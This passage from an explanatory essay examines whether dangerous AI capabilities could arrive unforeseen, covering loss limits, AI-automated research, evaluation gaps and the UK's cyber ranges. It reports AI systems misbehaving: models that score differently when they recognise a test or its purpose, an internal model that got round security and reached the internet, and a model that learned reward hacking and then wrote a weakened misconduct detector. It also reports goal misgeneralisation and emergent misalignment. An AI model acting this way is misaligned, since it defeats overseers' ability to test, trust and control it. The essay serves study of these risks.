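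Outside checks could catch some of this, but The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits calls for them. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.70 at Anthropic. Kaplan discusses placing independent evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could test every model on the same secret texts and correct for differences between tokenizers, much as Ivanov did with open models. Mowshowitz thinks the loss figures are useful even before anyone can compare companies, because the change in loss within one family of models matters most at first.

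The harder problem is where to put the limit. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which loss, the limit has to allow for a dangerous one arriving early. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers' best guess is a loss of 0.69, with a standard error of 0.02:

| Limit on loss | Chance that the dangerous ability appears before a model reaches the limit |
| --- | --- |
| 0.69 | 50% |
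| 0.71 | 16% |
| 0.73 | 2% |

If developers set the limit at their best guess of where danger begins, it would be too high half the time. To be fairly safe, they would have to stop at 0.73, well before they expected any danger, and give up any benefits between that point and their best guess. Stopping early would be expensive for companies. According to Altman and Brockman, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

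Real developers are in a worse position than this, because they also lack a reliable standard error. They could estimate one only from a record of past forecasts about which abilities would appear at which loss, and no such record exists. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is one forecast about unspecified abilities. This uncertainty is a reason to set the first limit close to the level of existing models and move it in small steps, with thorough tests after each one.

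A limit would also need to become stricter as post-training improved. If next year's methods let a model with a loss of 0.71 do what would take a loss of 0.69 today, the chance of failure with a limit of 0.73 would rise from 2% to 16%, even if nobody had trained a new model. Developers would have to retest models they pretrained years earlier, because further reinforcement learning could give those models new abilities without changing their recorded loss.

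## Whether AI-run research creates a tipping point

Forecasters who extend past trends assume that people will keep doing AI research at about the same speed. If AI systems take over that work, each better system could speed up the development of the next one. Of the thresholds proposed for AI, this feedback loop most resembles Fermi's chain reaction.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

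1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

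Step 4 needs more support than he gave it. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better than itself, the third adds 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires the improvements to keep coming at least as fast as before.

In another respect, Good assumed more than he needed to. The loop could start with systems that are capable enough to do AI research, even if people are still better at other things.

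### A model of the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse this version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. All progress would then come from software, by which they mean everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and network design.

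Many copies of an AI system could do research at once, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

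Even a huge workforce might not make progress accelerate, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that requires 18, those doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the three doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, efficiency in the example becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would slow real progress long before then.

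The general model has one main number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month:

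| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 0.17 months | 4.8 months |

Progress on the two sides of the tipping point takes a while to diverge. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about four months if r is 1.2 and about seven if it is 0.8. Society might have great difficulty coping with either pace, so an r below 1 is not very reassuring if the loop starts out fast.

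### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For example, if software efficiency doubled every 10 months while total research effort doubled every 14 months, r would be 1.4.

That is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports its central estimates for four other fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

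Most of these estimates favour acceleration, but the range for image recognition includes both outcomes. Epoch AI measured the amount of research by the number of researchers, which ignores any change in how good they were. It also measured how efficiently developers could train image-recognition systems, while the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on how efficiently it can run them. Eth and Davidson point out, however, that efficiency measures leave out new abilities, which they think have mattered more.

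### Chips, training time and human bottlenecks

Sceptics often argue that AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. Suppose that, with a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers increases their research output by only 50%. If r is 1.4, each software doubling takes 1.64 times as much research as the last. Each doubling would then take about 9% longer than the one before (1.64 ÷ 1.5) instead of 18% less time, so progress would slow down. The historical estimates of r could hide this problem, because human researchers had more and more computing power over the same period.

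Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This works well for ideas that can be tested on small models, but less well for methods that help only large models, as step-by-step reasoning once did.

Training a new model can also take months, which would limit how often the loop could repeat. A company could shorten its training runs as its methods improved, but it would then have to use some of the gain for speed instead of a better model. Some improvements, such as better prompts and software tools, don't require a new model. Davidson and Houlden, in a later and more detailed model of the loop, also account for diminishing returns when many researchers work in parallel and for how far software is from its limits. Each of these constraints could slow or end the loop, but none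 clearly prevents a short period of very fast progress.

Tasks that AI does badly could limit how much it speeds up research. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* noted that people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most twice as fast. If AI does 90%, the limit is 10 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. This limit lasts only until AI learns the last few tasks, so AI's share of the work could rise steadily for years and still produce an abrupt acceleration at the end.

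### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. But it also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

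An eightfold increase in code does not show that research output has grown as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluator METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Part of the reasoning is that, if coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produced. The eightfold increase suggests that other work limits coding less strictly than that, but it could also mean that much of the new code isn't very useful. One person in the discussion of Kwa's note says that easier coding makes it possible to test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before.

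In September 2026, Anthropic proposed more direct measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. If Claude did that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only about 35% faster. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

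Extending Anthropic's data, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and he thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a little more cautious, giving a better than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which may be wrong if people have kept the hardest for themselves.

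### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the loop has started. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic also gave the team internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staffing, the company's use of AI, and unreleased models' benchmark scores.

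METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

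When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people who saw only the public models would have underestimated the change.

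METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. New methods can also speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI, for example, attributes an earlier industry-wide acceleration to reasoning models, but most of that speed-up falls within METR's baseline period, so it can't explain much of METR's result.

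The public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said this material could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

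Even if the pace has doubled, r may not be above 1. A tool that made every researcher twice as productive, and then never improved, would double the pace once. In an explosion, the speed-up would keep growing as the models got better. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

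Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public evidence does not settle whether it will compound. Still, the assessment changed some minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

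### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). It said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

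In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

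In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could also declare the threshold met based on a forecast. Acting on a forecast makes sense if progress compounds, because by the time a company has measured one doubling, it may be well into the next. But the company then decides when its own forecast is high enough, and outsiders can't see the forecasts that Anthropic redacted.

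### What would be accidental about it

Companies are automating AI research deliberately, so that part would not be an accident. They could slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI by giving the AI systems doing the research fewer chips, at least while people still control the data centres.

The speed could be accidental, though. Suppose a company believes that r is 0.8, expects the first doubling to take a month, and schedules a safety review for six months later. It expects four complete doublings by then, a 16-fold improvement. If r is really 1.2, it will get nine, a 512-fold improvement. Epoch AI's range for image recognition includes both values of r. This could happen without an unexplained jump in any single model, because ordinary improvements would feed back into the research. Rules based on the number of chips would miss it, and a limit on loss would catch only the gains that came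 through pretraining.

The end point could be accidental too. A company might want systems slightly better than its own researchers and get a superintelligence, because nobody knows how far software can improve on existing chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". A company that sees this danger may still carry on because it expects to stop in time or fears that its rivals won't stop.

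Eth and Davidson suggest that governments could try to hold progress at a steady exponential rate. They compare this to how many governments tightened Covid restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. Governments would need up-to-date measurements from inside the companies, and they would have to act quickly, since at an r of 1.4 the tenth doubling in the table takes only about five days.

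The final system's objective might be the part of it that people intended least. Once AI systems choose the training data, rewards and design of their successors, people may have little direct say in what those successors work towards. Whether the final system met Good's condition that the machine be docile would then depend on choices that earlier machines made.

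## Whether a dangerous jump would be noticed in time

If developers can't forecast what a model will be able to do, they have to find out by testing it. A test protects people only if it happens before the model can do damage and brings out what the model can really do.

### When companies test

A company can test saved copies of a model during training, the finished model before staff start using it, and the final version before release. Tests before release come too late for some dangers, because a model that does AI research or works on the company's computers can cause harm before any customer uses it. Tests during training come earliest, but a model that has not yet been through reinforcement learning is usually bad at following instructions and using tools, so its scores may be a weak guide to what the finished system can do.

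Companies write safety frameworks that set out what they will test for and what they will do about the results. Early versions tied the testing schedule largely to "effective" computing power, which counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase or six months' worth of post-training improvements. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced risk reports due every three to six months.

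Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model with "High" dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company was also rewriting the framework. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it Critical for hacking. The Critical level was a reason for delay in August but did not prevent a release three months later, so a threshold's effect depends on what the company requires at the time of models that cross it.

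Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls the wait experimental.

### How much a model can gain between tests

METR measures a model's ability by how long its tasks take people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

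chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do anything a person can do in four hours. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. Success is also uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

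In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months:

| Time between tests | Growth in the time horizon |
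| --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |

A company that tested every three months could find a 27-hour horizon in one test and a 48-hour horizon in the next. If it considered a 40-hour horizon too dangerous, it would have to stop at about 22 hours to be sure of not passing 40 hours between tests. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves time for about one evaluation.

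These figures assume that progress follows the trend, but individual models can exceed it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The horizon therefore grew 2.4-fold, compared with 1.6-fold on the current trend. In March, Cotra concluded that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though on a different set of tasks.

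The trend is more reliable than the horizons. METR's usual method treats the times humans take on tasks as exact, although some rest on only a few attempts or on guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short by the usual difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

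The same multiple in task length can also be a bigger step in difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have required little improvement, but this doesn't explain the recent gains, which are on much longer tasks.

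A more basic objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of any research job. The objection applies less to hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, as in METR's tasks.

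### Why longer tasks are harder to test

METR's January 2026 task suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists do each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks. At METR's rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a suite equally far ahead of the models a year later would need tasks of about 320 hours and cost ten times as much. Each task would take a specialist eight weeks, during which the models' horizons would grow by another 40%.

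No program can score work that requires judgement, so evaluators can only check it slowly and in small amounts. They could therefore miss a sudden improvement in judgement for longer than one in programming. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are some evidence that machines are not about to take over AI research.

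### Why a test can read too low

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out the most a model can do. METR tries different software setups on a small set of tasks, then uses the best one on a larger set. The setup can change a score greatly, as with the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The testing budget also matters, because an attacker with more money could let a model work for longer than the evaluators did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated cyber time horizons in February 2026.

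Tests can also become too easy to tell strong models apart. A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right differ by about one answer on a 100-question test, but the second can complete tasks about ten times as long. METR had too few hard tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely, so the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a fivefold jump in ability could have gone unconfirmed. Hacking tests had the same problem by July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*.

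Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Leiphone's *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧*, an article from a Chinese technology site, describes a November 2026 OpenAI study in which six models scored 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower on safety tests than on similar tasks from ordinary use. Telling GPT-6.1 Sol only that it was in a test made little difference. When the researchers also told it what the test was for, its success rate rose from 63.4% to 91.6%, and when they gave it the opposite purpose, the rate fell to 17.6%. Because the score can differ by 74 points depending on the purpose the model is given, it is a poor measure of what the model will do elsewhere.

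OpenAI published a related finding the next day. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the scored items in a set of coding tasks described as capabilities research, but only about 10% when otherwise similar tasks were described as safety research. If a company had required extra safeguards at 15%, the model would have needed them based on the first result but not the second.

Evaluators can check the effect of better elicitation by trying another setup, and they can deal with a saturated test by adding harder tasks. A model that adjusts its behaviour to a test's apparent purpose is more difficult to deal with, because it may do the same on the harder tasks. Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary use, but they can't safely let a model attack a real power station to see whether the attack would succeed.

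### The UK's cyber ranges

AISI, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses leading from the attacker's first access to the final target. At the start of April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it that month. GPT-5.5 was the second model to succeed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks such abilities increasingly arise as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer trying to improve a model's programming could unintentionally make it much better at hacking.

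AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

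| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

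The change from GPT-5.6 Sol looks large even though the results have limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%.

Zero Energy alone gave no warning, because no model partly succeeded before another succeeded every time. Tests with many tasks showed a less abrupt change between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard ones rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so human difficulty ratings may not predict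 how hard a challenge is for a model.

People who followed AISI's work had some notice, since about seven months passed between the first success on the weak network and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened one. AISI also knew that progress was speeding up. It cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then beat that trend too. Even at the February rate, horizons would have doubled during the five months it took to build Zero Energy, so a range designed to challenge current models could be too easy by the time it was ready.

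The final warning was much shorter. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on 17 November, and AISI announced its results on 1 December. OpenAI and the government could have known the result a few days before the release, but the owners of ordinary networks learned of it two weeks afterwards.

### Models that stay inside the companies

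*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

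The companies have confirmed some of the background. OpenAI disclosed in September that it had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, Axios reported. It paused training that month after an internal model got round security measures and gained access to the internet. Amodei confirmed on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, but said no incident had prompted the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

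Neither company has confirmed how many employees want models held back, or that any model is impossible to control, and outsiders have little way to check. When METR examined the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mills writes that the internal models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, so even this alarming account does not describe a superintelligence.

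Holding a model back would protect the public from misuse by customers, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Holding it back would also remove the tests that come with a release and the millions of users who discover what a model can do. The most important tests would then be those run before internal use, which the public would know the least about.

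### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in 2026 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those for later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

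A developer can calculate the computing power used in training before training starts, and a model can't lower that number by behaving differently in a test. Critics usually object that it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for some dangerous ability by two-thirds each year. If the ability first took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the EU's threshold. A jump in the ability of a model already above the threshold would not trigger anything new, because the law would already cover the model.

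The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, but to do so in time it needs evidence of what the model can do. Supporters of computing thresholds see them as a way to decide which developers must run tests. That purpose is more modest and easier to defend than measuring danger, but protection then depends on how good and how frequent the tests are. California's law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. If time horizons keep growing at the rate METR currently measures, a developer's best model could have nearly twice the time horizon by the next summary.

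## What objectives appear in systems when nobody chose them

Capability tests don't show what a model will try to do. Unplanned objectives are easiest to study in simple games, where researchers know exactly what the training rewarded and can watch what the agent does when circumstances change.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where it started on the left and the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens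 when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an objective other than the one its training rewarded.

Looking for coins and running to the right both scored 10 on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two objectives, as with the maze whose doors were all red. Running right was also probably easier to learn, since an agent can do it without recognising a coin.

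Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variety helped further. If an agent that always runs right misses the coin in those levels, it averages 9.8 points while a coin-seeker averages 10, so training favours the coin-seeker. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them in the rest of it.

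Other mistakes were harder to remove. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept doing so even when the researchers varied the cheese's position around that corner during training, until the positions covered quite a large area. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape.

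One experiment is directly relevant to the pessimists' worry that AI systems will acquire resources. An agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key helped the agent score. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent often collected them all before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as if they were a goal in themselves. Bostrom argues that a system would seek resources after working out that they serve its goal, but this agent didn't need that reasoning to collect keys.

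These experiments support the pessimists' claim that a capable system can have the wrong objective even if its developers reward exactly what they want. The coin problem was easy to fix, which supports the optimists, but developers whose system turned out far more capable than they expected would be less likely to know what to vary in training.

### Misconduct that spreads

Language models can also pick up much more from their training than the behaviour it rewards. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several well-behaved models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples, in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and it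 was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not change this way either. That code also had flaws, but the assistant had a good reason to include them, whereas an assistant that slips flaws into someone's program without a good reason is behaving badly. One explanation is that the models learned to play a malicious or careless character who also answers other questions badly.

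That explanation fits the view of language models as simulators of many characters better than it fits the idea of a single hidden goal. But it weakens the optimists' case, because a narrow flaw in the training data can change which character the model plays, and a developer might not notice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common ways of correcting emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it reappears only in certain contexts.

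Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a cause that arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a broken program pass its tests. Just as their model learned to do this, its misconduct scores rose sharply on every test, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Nobody had trained it in the other misconduct, which included cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. The Decoder reports that when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

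In grokking, a model gains an ability late and abruptly, whereas here the abrupt change was in how the model used abilities it largely already had. The timing matters for accidents because a developer who tested the model's conduct shortly before it discovered the cheat would have got a reassuring result and had no reason to expect a different one a little later in the same run.

Ordinary safety training, in which people rate the model's answers, only partly solved the problem, and the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model could still learn to cheat, but the cheating was less likely to lead to sabotage and lying. Strict instructions not to cheat made the problem worse.

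This seems backwards, but it matches the result with educational code. Training that rewards a model for cheating after telling it not to also rewards disobedience, whereas if the model has permission, cheating is just another way of doing the task. The result gives the optimists an easy remedy that doesn't require developers to find every loophole. But developers have to use it before the damage is done, and a model that has learned to cheat is still a poor choice for work that nobody can check.

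### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

If the third view is right and language models have no stable objective, a model's choices should not be very consistent with one another. Researchers can measure this consistency, but two large studies appear to have found opposite results.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model may simply favour the first one. They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome a score μ and an amount of random variation σ:

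chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

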